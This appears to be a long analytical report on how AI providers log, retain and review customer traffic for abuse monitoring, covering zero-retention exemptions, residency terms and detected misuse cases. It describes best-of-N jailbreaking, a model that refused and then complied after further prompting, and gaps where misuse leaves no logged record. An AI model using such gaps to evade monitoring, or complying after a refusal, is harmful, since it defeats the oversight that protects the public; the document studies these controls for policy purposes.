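In May 2026, one of Anthropic's biological classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain and fever for months, to study how it spreads and escapes the immune system. The classifier blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic still investigated because the work was to take place at a military research institute.

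The investigators found a platform that gave AI model access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. The platform used a zero-retention service, which hid the content of its traffic. But its developers also used Claude to build their software through other accounts, whose traffic was readable. The developers discussed their customers in that traffic, including how sensitive those customers were to Anthropic's blocks, and this helped expose what the platform was doing through the zero-retention service.

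Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the platform's traffic, and informed other AI companies and government authorities. The operator regained access within days. The scientists also continued to reach Claude through companies with zero-retention terms. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

Anthropic cites the case as a reason to keep data. The case supports this, but Anthropic also had its 30-day rule to defend, which had taken effect in June and which it expected customers to dislike. Anthropic wrote the account itself and withheld the names of the institutions and countries involved, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

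### A network of dating apps

A Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to operate many of the profiles on them. The apps presented these profiles as human. In the two weeks of April 2026 that it examined, Anthropic counted over 4,700 AI personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people, and about 2.36 million messages. Anthropic does not say how long the apps had been running.

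Claude's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play service. No single exchange showed the deception or the payments, and Claude stayed in character in almost all the conversations Anthropic sampled. To recognise the fraud, investigators needed to know how the whole business worked. They had documents from the apps' developers, the number of personas, and evidence that the studio mixed the personas with real people it paid to make video calls.

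Anthropic banned the studio's accounts, including those of its employees, and informed Apple, Google and the other AI companies whose models the studio used. Anthropic does not say which record first led it to the studio. Most of the accounts belonged to networks that resell access to AI models, and Anthropic says it often catches such accounts through its broader detection of account abuse. The first record may therefore have been in the system data.

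### Operators who documented their own campaigns

Some operations came to light because the people running them used ChatGPT for their paperwork. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an account linked to a person in Chinese law enforcement, who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later had it edit status reports on a much larger programme of what Chinese officials called "cyber special operations".

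The reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. They also described many earlier operations against critics in China and abroad, involving at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI banned the user and found online activity that matched some of the tactics in the reports. A check on the first request alone would have shown only that the model had refused, and OpenAI learned about the rest from the user's later documents.

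A Russian operation, which OpenAI calls Dark Clark in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, made a similar mistake. Its members used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operation ran a fake research centre in Latin America and tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The operators said it was active by May 2026, and OpenAI announced in October that it had banned their accounts.

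Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the centre's published material was original research by local employees who apparently did not know whom they worked for. A search for AI-written propaganda would therefore have missed much of it. The internal reports were more revealing. OpenAI shared its findings with the authorities.

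This kind of evidence can be unreliable because people exaggerate in reports to their managers. OpenAI makes a similar point about a romance scam in Cambodia, whose operators used ChatGPT to produce daily reports on how much money they could still take from each victim. The reports implied hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure.

### What the threat reports leave out

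The threat reports show that developers can find serious misuse in stored traffic, but not what share of it they find. The 832 banned accounts could be most of the offenders or a small fraction of them. Anthropic says the cases it reports are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. It does not publish how many accounts its systems flagged, how many of those its reviewers cleared, or how many customers it banned by mistake. Without these figures, nobody outside the company can do the calculation above with real numbers.

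Published cases include only operations that were detected. They may also overrepresent careless operators, who are easier to find, since several operators named their employers or described their plans in their prompts.

Anthropic reports some failures. In one case involving Chinese security agencies, Claude refused a request but complied after further prompting. In another such case, it helped across many sessions without any intervention. Anthropic says it is using these findings to improve its safeguards and training, but it does not say how much of the activity took place before it noticed.

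METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, has raised doubts about a related part of Anthropic's monitoring. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with the company that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend), mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

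METR assessed how well Anthropic would notice a misaligned model, not how well it catches customers who break the rules. The section it reviewed, in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), concentrates on the company's internal use of its own models. METR's review was also fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The review doesn't show what share of abusive customers Anthropic misses, but it gives customers and governments a reason to ask for measured error rates before they rely on a developer's description of its own monitoring.

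## How residency and zero-retention contracts change what is logged

Providers often sell the choice of where they store abuse-monitoring logs together with the separate choice of whether they keep such logs at all. OpenAI, for example, requires API customers to have special retention terms to use a region outside the United States.

### OpenAI's log and the two exemptions

Besides the abuse-monitoring log, OpenAI stores API text as "application state", which is whatever a feature needs to save to work, such as an uploaded file or a conversation the customer wants to continue later. The same prompt may be in both stores.

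Almost every API feature writes to the 30-day log by default. Audio transcription is one of the few exceptions.

Modified abuse monitoring (MAM) covers only the log, not application state. If a Japanese hospital with MAM uses software that sends prompts through OpenAI's Responses API, OpenAI still saves each response on its servers for at least 30 days as application state, separate from the log, unless the software's programmers turn storage off. It is unclear whether OpenAI's abuse investigators may open a MAM customer's saved responses.

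Zero data retention (ZDR) goes further by overriding the storage setting, so a request to save a response has no effect. However, some features need storage, and ZDR does not switch them off. If the hospital uploads a document through the Files API, OpenAI may keep it until someone deletes it. OpenAI may also hold encrypted intermediate results of a prompt on the GPU machine for up to 24 hours to avoid repeating the same computation.

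OpenAI must approve each customer for either exemption. The clause that makes these customers "responsible for ensuring their users abide by OpenAI's policies" also requires them to meet any legal duties to moderate or report content, but it does not require them to keep or review their own logs. A hospital could arguably comply by giving its staff a written policy, and then learn of misuse only when OpenAI blocked a request.

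### Regions outside the United States

API customers who choose the US region can keep ordinary logging. For any other region, OpenAI must approve them for one of its abuse-monitoring controls, and they must sign a retention amendment. In eight of the nine non-US regions, the control must be MAM or ZDR. In Europe, the ninth, OpenAI also accepts Safety Retention, described below, and an arrangement in which it stores encrypted text that automated systems can check but people normally cannot read.

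This link between region and retention dates from February 2025, when OpenAI launched European data residency. The term covered two different storage policies. OpenAI promised to process European API requests in the region without storing them, and to store ChatGPT Enterprise conversations in Europe.

If the Japanese hospital chooses the Japanese region, OpenAI removes the text from the hospital's log rather than moving the log to Japan. Japanese investigators could later find out what a user had asked only if the hospital had kept its own records or used a feature that saves application state.

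OpenAI does not explain the condition. One plausible reason is that its API residency promise covers only the storage that a feature needs to function, and no feature needs an abuse log. OpenAI also sends a copy of ChatGPT Business traffic to the United States for monitoring, which suggests that it does much of its monitoring there. Removing the text from the log means OpenAI doesn't have to build a monitoring store in every region or export text that the customer wanted kept in the region.

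The condition makes misuse harder to investigate outside the United States. A Canadian company that only wants its data stored in Canada, and has no objection to monitoring, still has to accept MAM or ZDR. OpenAI then loses the stored text it could have used to compare the company's requests.

### How OpenAI can withdraw an exemption

Under its Safety Retention clause, OpenAI can declare a model ineligible for Modified Abuse Monitoring (MAM) or Zero Data Retention (ZDR) for a particular customer if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". OpenAI may then keep the content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and its reviewers may read it. The rest of the customer's traffic stays exempt.

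OpenAI has to notify the customer in writing before it starts keeping prompts. This is fair to a hospital that has made promises to its patients, but it means the record contains nothing from before the notice. An employee misusing the model at an honest company may never hear of the notice, but a company that is itself misusing the model can change its behaviour or move to another provider before OpenAI has kept any prompts.

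It is also unclear whether the hospital could keep its Japanese storage if OpenAI used the clause. OpenAI lists Safety Retention as an acceptable control for Europe but not for Japan or the other seven regions.

### Google Cloud

For its ordinary Gemini models, Google starts logging only when automated classifiers detect suspicious activity that needs investigation. It may then log the customer's prompts for up to 90 days, in the region or group of regions that the customer chose for its project. Authorised employees may read the flagged prompts and ask the customer to explain them. If the customer doesn't deal with the problem, Google may suspend the customer's access. Google does not encrypt these logs with customer-managed keys, so a customer cannot stop reviewers from reading them by withdrawing its key.

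Google can keep these prompts three times as long as OpenAI normally keeps its log, which helps with slow investigations. If a user raises suspicion in early September, Google can still read the prompts in late November. But Google's log is much narrower than OpenAI's because it depends on a classifier detecting something first. If Google repaired a faulty classifier, it would have little old traffic to run it on.

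This logging applies only to customers on Google's standard online terms. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default. A ministry is more likely to have such an agreement than a start-up that signs up online, so the exemption probably covers many of the organisations that care most about residency. In August 2026, Google still let other customers request an exemption through a form, but by November it had removed the form from its terms.

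Google has stricter rules for what it calls "Advanced AI", a group of powerful models from other developers. The label covers all versions of OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna, and of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. Google logs every prompt sent to these models and every answer they return, and keeps the log in the customer's region for up to 30 days. Both Google and the models' developers run automated tools on the logged data. For Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the customer must also allow Google to share the data with Anthropic.

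Before using these models, a customer must accept Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* for each project, which instructs Google to store the text outside the customer's own account and let authorised staff read it where necessary. The addendum overrides conflicting terms in the rest of the contract, so a master agreement does not exempt a customer by itself. Some developers allow zero data retention (ZDR) for specific models, but only with their approval. Google set the maximum retention period at 60 days in May 2026 and had cut it to 30 by the end of July.

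A ministry with a master agreement could therefore use two models in the same project, an ordinary Gemini model with no abuse-monitoring log and GPT-6 Sol with a complete one. Both would meet the same promise about where the data is stored. Google turns prompt logging off by default for other developers' models without the "Advanced AI" label. It has separate terms for one of its own models, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), whose logs it keeps inside the customer's environment.

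A customer that is exempt from abuse monitoring may still leave text elsewhere on Google's systems. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists several other stores that a customer has to avoid or switch off:

- **Google Search.** If Gemini uses Google Search to support its answers, Google keeps the search queries for up to three days, without linking them to the customer. Customers cannot turn this off while using the feature.
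- **Google Maps.** Google keeps prompts and answers that draw on Maps for 30 days, for debugging.
- **Caching.** By default, Google's published Gemini models keep cached data for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests.
- **Deep Research.** Google saves the prompts and results of this research agent for seven days.

Google does not keep these records to look for misuse, but they still matter to customers who want zero data retention (ZDR) because they worry about leaks or legal demands.

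### Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock is the AWS service for running AI models from several developers. In April 2026, AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* still assured customers that Bedrock did not store their inputs or outputs. AWS has since made exceptions for some newer models.

The European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* sets out different rules for each developer's models. For OpenAI's models, except four whose weights anyone can download, AWS keeps traffic that a classifier has flagged for up to 30 days and analyses it automatically. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what the classifiers flag. For older Claude models such as Opus 4.8, it keeps nothing. AWS shares none of the retained text with the developers.

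A log of flagged traffic can leave out most of an account's requests. In the earlier example with invented figures, an abusive account sent 200 requests and collected four flags on average, so Bedrock's log for an OpenAI model would contain only about four of those requests. An automated system could use the logged requests to check whether the flags were mistakes, but it would struggle to work out what the account was trying to do.

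Customers can set their own limit on retention. AWS's *Data retention* describes a mode called "none", in which AWS writes no prompts or answers to lasting storage. If a customer in this mode calls a model that requires retention, Bedrock blocks the request and returns an error, so an organisation can't agree to logging by accident. The account setting applies to one region at a time, so a company that wants "none" in several regions has to set it in each. Administrators can prevent staff from choosing any other mode.

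Customers must select a separate mode for human review, "aws_review", before they can use Fable 5 or 5.1. A customer that wants to use a model without its usual retention has to apply for zero data retention (ZDR). Eligible customers can ask AWS for ZDR on OpenAI's models, while Anthropic decides who qualifies for it on Claude.

If a customer enables cross-region processing, Bedrock can also process a request in a different region from the one where the customer sent it. AWS then stores any retained text in the region that processed the request.

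AWS lists only two differences for Bedrock in the European Sovereign Cloud, the available models and features, so its monitoring rules appear to be the same there. The choice of models probably matters more. In May 2026, Fröhlich and Söldner reported in *AWS Sovereign Cloud* that Amazon planned to add its own Nova 2 Lite and downloadable models from Mistral and OpenAI. AWS does not apply its 30-day retention to any of these. If a customer used only these models, AWS would normally have no stored text to investigate, even though it would be running the models itself.

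### Microsoft Azure

Azure's rule is the reverse of Bedrock's. Microsoft keeps the abuse-monitoring log in the customer's chosen geography even when a "Global" deployment processes the prompt on another continent.

Microsoft monitors for patterns as well as single violations. In its 2025 description of the system, classifiers first label harmful content and rate its severity. Other software then scores the customer's behaviour, taking account of how often harmful content appears and whether it seems deliberate. Repeated attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules would raise the score.

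If the score is high enough, the system may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review. Another AI model usually reviews the sample first, and the monitoring system does not store the text for this step. Microsoft employees review harder cases, and the system keeps the log for them. If they confirm abuse, Microsoft emails the customer and usually gives it a chance to explain or fix the problem.

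Microsoft does not state a retention period in its current data privacy terms. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a Microsoft employee told a customer that the company kept prompts and answers for up to 30 days (Singh, 2025). A customer that needs a firm limit should get one in its contract.

Microsoft also calls its exemption modified abuse monitoring, and it ends both the storage and the human review. Microsoft offers it only to customers that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, and may apply stricter criteria for some advanced models. An approved customer can check the "ContentLogging" value in the Azure portal, which is "false" when storage for abuse monitoring is off. This is useful to an auditor, although it is Microsoft's own report about its systems.

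Automated review can continue under the exemption. If it finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer's access or ask the customer to turn human review back on. OpenAI can impose Safety Retention after giving notice, whereas Microsoft asks for the customer's agreement and may impose further restrictions if the customer refuses.

These terms cover models that Microsoft sells directly, including OpenAI's, while Claude runs on Azure under different terms. According to InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026), Anthropic processes the data itself, and automatic safeguards can send flagged content to Anthropic's safety team, outside Azure. In July 2026 customers could not choose to keep the processing in Europe. One practitioner said that a large Dutch bank had barred Anthropic's models on the service for this reason. An organisation that has approved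 Azure for OpenAI's models therefore has to check Claude's terms separately before using it there.

### Suspected child abuse images

OpenAI makes an exception for suspected child sexual abuse images under both Zero Data Retention (ZDR) and Modified Abuse Monitoring (MAM), and scans the images and files that customers submit to find them. AWS has a similar exception, under which it may block the request, store and review the flagged image, and report it to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) or another authority.

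OpenAI points to a legal duty to report such material. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), an online provider must report apparent violations to NCMEC's CyberTipline "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of them. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises US laws, a report also counts as a request to preserve the material for one year.

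The law does not require providers to monitor users or scan for this material, but OpenAI and AWS have chosen to scan. They must report an apparent offence once they know of it. This may be why they keep the image for a person to check, since a classifier's alert could be a mistake.

OpenAI applies the exception only to images, so it does not create a record of text conversations about abuse or requests about malware or weapons. "Zero" retention can therefore coexist with a targeted exception that customers know about in advance. Companies could define similar exceptions for other dangers, but they would keep much more innocent material because malware and biological research have many legitimate uses.

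### What real-time checks still catch

Real-time blocks continue under zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes them for the specialised models GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI may reject a suspicious request from a ZDR customer, or cut off an answer while the model is writing it. It adds these blocks on single requests for ZDR customers, while for everyone else it relies on limiting access after repeated suspicious activity.

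On Azure, Microsoft blocks a prompt or answer that exceeds the severity threshold for a category such as violence or self-harm, and the error message names the category. Customers can adjust the thresholds, and Microsoft may approve some to turn the filters off.

Providers can also count flags without keeping the prompts. OpenAI limits a ZDR customer's access once suspicious cyber activity passes certain thresholds, so it must keep some tally. Anthropic says it retains the results of its safety classifiers under its ZDR arrangements. These records allow basic monitoring across requests. For example, a provider can see that one account has triggered the same classifier ten times in a week.

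OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes how the company responds when an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5 or later models. OpenAI returns an error and emails the organisation a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model.

Customers can send OpenAI a "safety identifier", a different code for each user, so that OpenAI can trace misuse to one person and block only that user. This would help with the reseller in the earlier example, whose single account hid one abusive pupil among 1,000. But the customer has to supply the codes and, as OpenAI warns, stop blocked users from opening new accounts. OpenAI also said in spring 2026 that it could not unblock an individual identifier, so a researcher flagged by mistake could stay blocked.

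A provider that keeps only flag counts can't later read what caused the flags. In the earlier calculation, a threshold of four flags left about 19,000 innocent accounts to clear. Under ZDR, the provider has to ask those customers to explain themselves, suspend thousands of innocent accounts, or raise the threshold and miss most offenders.

Misuse that never triggers a classifier leaves even less evidence. The Moscow purchasing manager's requests for quotes looked like office work, so a provider with zero data retention would probably have had only the account records and no classifier flags.

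### Default terms compared

The table shows the default terms for abuse monitoring as of late 2026 and omits the exceptions for child abuse images. The Bedrock entries follow the European edition of AWS's documentation.

| Service and models | Content logged | Place | Maximum normal duration | Human review | Exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Prompts and answers from almost all features | No region promised by default | 30 days | Authorised employees and contractors | MAM or ZDR, with OpenAI's approval |
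| Google Cloud, ordinary Gemini models | Prompts, after a classifier detects suspicious activity | Customer's region | 90 days | Authorised employees, for flagged prompts | Automatic with a master agreement |
| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" from OpenAI and Anthropic | All prompts and answers | Customer's region | 30 days | Authorised staff, where necessary | ZDR for some models, with the developer's approval |
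| Amazon Bedrock, OpenAI's models without downloadable weights | Flagged prompts and answers | Region that processed the request | 30 days | None | ZDR on request, for eligible customers |
| Amazon Bedrock, Claude Opus 4.8 | None | None | None | None | Not needed |
| Azure, models sold by Microsoft | A sample of flagged prompts and answers | Customer's geography | Not stated; 30 days according to Singh | Microsoft employees, for harder cases | Modified abuse monitoring, with Microsoft's approval |

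## Mandatory retention for the most capable models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with a requirement that every prompt and answer is kept for 30 days. The requirement applies on every platform that sells the models, including to customers whose contracts promise zero data retention (ZDR).

The retention rule made no difference to most users, because Anthropic already kept conversations from consumers and from businesses without a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement. It affected organisations that had negotiated one. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned clients that using either model voids the agreement for that traffic, with no opt-out. Organisations that refused to have their data retained could keep ZDR on Anthropic's other models.

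### The models covered

The rule applies to what Anthropic calls "covered models". Anthropic designates a model as covered when its abilities, for example in software engineering or cybersecurity, are substantially greater than those of earlier generations and would make misuse more dangerous. The definition contains no test score or other measurable threshold, so Anthropic decides which models qualify.

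In June, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By November, Anthropic had added versions 5.1 and 5.2 of each, making six. Any business can buy Fable. Mythos is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only approved partners can use it. The retention rule doesn't cover Claude Opus 5.5 or Anthropic's other models.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic requires retention mainly because some misuse campaigns are visible only across many requests. One example it gives is "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which a user sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. A classifier may label the successful attempt harmless, but the failed attempts around it would appear in a stored log.

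This example is weaker than the espionage campaigns Anthropic also cites, because a provider can count blocked requests even under ZDR, and that count alone would reveal hundreds of failures in an hour.

Anthropic added another reason in September. Some attackers use credentials stolen from a legitimate company, and Anthropic says these cases are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Even a bank that trusts all its staff faces this risk, because an outsider may be using its account.

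### Access and deletion

Only a small group of approved Anthropic reviewers can open the text. Eligible organisations can also control the encryption keys and receive a log of who had access to their data. According to Forrester, Anthropic promises not to train new models on the text or use it for anything except safety.

Text is deleted automatically after 30 days unless the automated systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Anthropic says flagged text is rare, but an innocent customer's text can be kept longer if a classifier flags it by mistake.

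The published periods also differ slightly. Anthropic's list of covered models gives "at least 30 days", its retention policy gives 30 days, and AWS says "up to 30 days". A law firm that has promised a client deletion by a certain date would need the exact period in its contract.

### Where the retained text sits

Where the text is stored and who can examine it depend on where the customer buys the model. The table shows the default arrangements in late 2026.

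| Where the customer buys the model | Where the retained text sits | Who may examine it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform, directly or through AWS | With Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | With AWS, in the region that processed the request | AWS |
| Google Cloud | With Google, in the customer's region | Google, and Anthropic's automated tools |
| Microsoft Foundry | Probably on Anthropic's systems, with no choice of region | Anthropic |

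AWS appears twice because it sells Claude in two ways. Claude Platform on AWS is Anthropic's service, and Anthropic handles the retained data as it would for a direct customer. Amazon Bedrock is AWS's service, and its terms changed considerably during 2026.

**Amazon Bedrock.** In its launch post of 9 June, AWS told customers that once they accepted retention, "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". A week later, AWS still required customers to choose the "provider_data_share" mode, under which it shared their prompts and answers with Anthropic. But Anthropic wrote in the July version of its retention policy that text retained through Bedrock "stays in AWS".

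Chris Farris, a researcher at the security firm Securosis, suggested that both statements could be true if the text is kept in AWS's storage and Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read it there. He complained that neither company had given a clear answer in writing.

By 1 September AWS had changed the arrangement. When it launched Fable 5.1, AWS said that Amazon's own staff would do the human review inside AWS and that the model did not require sharing with Anthropic. In November AWS called the old sharing mode "legacy" and said that sharing content with model developers "is not supported today". Customers that had chosen the old mode did not need to switch, because AWS now treated it like the new one.

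The two companies' statements now agree, mainly because AWS changed its terms. The change also weakens part of Anthropic's case for retention. If Anthropic cannot read Bedrock traffic, it cannot compare that traffic with requests on its own platform, and it has to rely on AWS to notice a misuse campaign.

**Google Cloud.** Customers who use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must let Google share its log with Anthropic, yet Anthropic says the logged text "stays in GCP" (Google's cloud). Farris' explanation would also apply here if Anthropic's tools analyse the text in Google's storage.

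In August, Google mentioned only its own automated tools and warned that zero data retention might not be possible. By November, Google Cloud said that model developers also ran tools on the logs, and that some offered zero data retention for approved projects. Anthropic may have gained no new access, since Google already required log sharing in August. Google had added OpenAI's models to the same terms by November, which may explain the broader wording.

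**Microsoft.** Customers of Microsoft Foundry, the Azure service that sells Claude, can run some Claude models on Azure's machines. Anthropic also stores retained content for these models on Azure, according to its *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. But every version of Fable and Mythos runs only on Anthropic's infrastructure, under a "Global" deployment. Customers can't restrict the processing to the United States, though they can for Opus 5.5 on Azure.

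Fable 5 is also an optional model in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word and other Office programs. Microsoft normally treats Anthropic as its subcontractor there, but says that for models with mandatory retention, Anthropic handles the data independently under its own terms. These models are off until an administrator enables them. Microsoft warns that data may leave the customer's geographic boundaries and that "the model provider, not Microsoft, controls how data is stored and processed".

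### The customers' objections

Farris mainly objected that companies had chosen Bedrock because it kept their text away from the model developers. Under the June terms, Anthropic became a "sub-processor", an extra company with access to personal data. A European customer would have had to revise its contracts, its data processing records and its legal justification for each use. Farris also pointed out that Anthropic, as a US company, is subject to the CLOUD Act wherever it stores the text.

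InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) collected reactions from users. A German practitioner called the terms a "deal breaker" and expected many European companies to agree. Another user handled health data, which American organisations may share with a supplier only under a contract called a business associate agreement. That user had one with AWS but not with Anthropic. These Reddit comments don't show how many companies turned the model down, but the health example is a specific legal obstacle. Anthropic has since published a list of the configurations its own business associate agreements cover.

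Customers also complained about how AWS introduced the change. Anyone with a suitable access key could turn on sharing for a whole account with one command, and AWS recorded that command in a different log from most Bedrock activity. Administrators could block this with an AWS control, but Farris said AWS had not published the instructions when the model launched. A programmer at a hospital could therefore have ended the hospital's zero-retention arrangement before its security team knew this was possible.

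Microsoft was selling Fable 5 but also had concerns about the model's retention terms. On 10 June Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of the model while its lawyers studied the terms, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* adds that Microsoft worried that staff might give the model confidential information and told them to use Microsoft's alternatives.

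Forrester warned that a software supplier could start using Fable overnight without telling its customers. A bank that had refused to use Fable might then have its text retained through the supplier's product.

On 12 June, in a separate dispute, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw both models from all users, citing a US export-control directive, InfoQ reported. Lutkus (2026), in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, notes that Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July with the retention rule unchanged. A ministry outside the United States can therefore store its data at home and still lose access to the model.

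### Anthropic's reply

In its August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic expected its retention rule to be unpopular and to pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. It still considered retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

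OpenAI, the main competitor, did not follow Anthropic. About a week after the risk report, it previewed its plan to detect such patterns without reading customers' data. Anthropic's willingness to lose business suggests that it believed its argument, but does not show that the argument was right.

### The temporary return of ZDR

On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets automated systems monitor traffic that the customer stores in its own cloud account. Until EFS is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, but not Mythos, with zero data retention (ZDR).

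Anthropic designed EFS for organisations whose privacy or regulatory duties make it hard for them to let Anthropic hold their data. Anthropic or the cloud provider contacts organisations it considers eligible, and others can apply through a form. By November, AWS was granting ZDR on these models to Bedrock customers who qualified for EFS.

The arrangement covers only a customer's own internal business applications. A bank could let its analysts use Fable to review loan files, but apparently could not use it to run a public chatbot. Some companies that build products on Claude may offer ZDR to their own business customers, on terms they agree with Anthropic.

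ZDR customers must still follow Anthropic's usage policy. The real-time classifiers still check their traffic, and Anthropic can act against an account. It can also change or withdraw the arrangement, for example after misuse. AWS says ZDR is available until 31 December 2026, while Anthropic says only that it is available for a limited time.

For those months, Anthropic gives up the stored text that it described in August as essential. The restrictions reduce the risk somewhat, because a platform that resells access to unknown scientists, like the one in the chikungunya case, would not qualify as internal use. But limiting ZDR to respectable companies does little about stolen credentials, and a large bank's account would be an attractive target.

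### Who could change the terms

Anthropic imposed one rule on customers of three cloud companies much larger than itself. AWS built new settings for the rule and later took on the human review that Anthropic demanded. A developer can impose such rules as long as customers want its best model and cannot get an equivalent elsewhere on better terms.

Some customers also had power. Anthropic says it worked on EFS with more than 100 of them, and that it talked with a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. It also consulted a group whose members include the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Citi and Wells Fargo. Twelve weeks after the rule took effect, Anthropic had promised these customers a different system, and those who were eligible had ZDR in the meantime.

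Competition probably helped. The Stack noted that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, so Anthropic could have lost these customers to a rival. It is hard to tell how much each pressure contributed, especially because the account of the consultation comes from Anthropic.

The customers Anthropic names are mostly American companies, and it names no government. A small clinic in Portugal with the same confidentiality duties can apply for ZDR, but it had much less chance to influence the terms. The banks changed who would hold the text and who would review it, but even they did not get Anthropic to give up monitoring across requests.

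### Residency duties and retention

A duty to keep data in the country does not by itself rule out a 30-day log. Google keeps its log in the customer's region, and a Bedrock customer can meet the duty if it can confine processing to an acceptable region. This was difficult for European customers when Fable 5.1 launched because, outside its US government cloud, AWS announced only US and global routing for the model. Under global routing, AWS could store a French bank's text on another continent.

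On Microsoft Foundry, even zero data retention (ZDR) would not satisfy a strict residency duty, because the processing could still happen abroad. A Foundry customer with such a duty needs a regional deployment more than a shorter retention period.

Storing logs locally may not satisfy confidentiality duties. Customers told Anthropic that strict rules govern who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. Even a log kept in the customer's own city could break those rules if an outside reviewer could open it. The CLOUD Act creates a similar problem because US authorities can use it to demand data that US providers store abroad.

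Retention itself is the problem only for customers who have promised that nobody will keep the text. Many of the regulated customers had evidently made no such promise, because they welcomed a system that keeps the same kind of log in their own cloud accounts. Wells Fargo, for example, wanted its logs in an environment it managed, under its own keys, and was content for Anthropic to run the detection.

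## Automated monitoring of data the customer holds

In the system that Wells Fargo wanted, the bank stores the text, Anthropic's software searches it for patterns, and the bank's own staff read whatever the software flags. Developers used to do all of this themselves. OpenAI and Google have designed similar systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all want to keep comparing many requests while reducing or ending their own employees' access to the text.

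Under these designs, zero data retention (ZDR) means only that the developer keeps no prompts. Someone still has to store them so that the software can compare them. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade article, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. A ministry that chose ZDR to leave no text for a thief or a court to find would lose that protection, because its own cloud account would hold the record.

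### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) on 19 August 2026. It is for eligible enterprise and API customers, and The Next Web notes that consumer ChatGPT plans are outside it. In the ZDR version, a request goes through these steps:

1. The existing real-time checks judge the request and the answer individually.
2. The text stays in storage that the customer controls.
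3. Automated systems read related interactions together and look for patterns of misuse.
4. If they find one, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the problem. The customer receives a fuller alert.
5. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate in its own records and appeal.

Suppose a customer's employee asks about a weakness in a company's software one day and about evading that company's security products the next. OpenAI might learn only that the customer's account had produced a serious cybersecurity alert. The customer could read both conversations and find out who wrote them.

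OpenAI has not published its list of categories or its severity scale. If there were 20 categories and five levels of severity, OpenAI could receive 100 different signals, each carrying at most about 6.6 bits of information (log₂ 100). Such a signal would reveal almost nothing about a patient or a merger, but it would also give OpenAI little evidence for judging the case.

OpenAI says it can use the signal to decide whether enforcement is necessary. Its staff cannot open the text to check for a mistake, even after an alert. A hospital that wants to appeal can share the relevant records, but those may be the records it adopted PSP to protect.

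In the earlier calculation with invented figures, about 190 innocent accounts and 51 guilty ones remained for human reviewers after a program had read the flagged accounts' stored history. PSP could keep the program but would remove OpenAI's reviewers. Nearly four in five of the remaining alerts would concern innocent accounts, and OpenAI would have to rely on the customers to identify them.

### How software reads text that staff cannot

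OpenAI also said in August that it was developing a version in which it stores the text itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's employees would have no copy of the keys. The monitoring software would still have to read the text, so OpenAI's machines would need some way to decrypt it.

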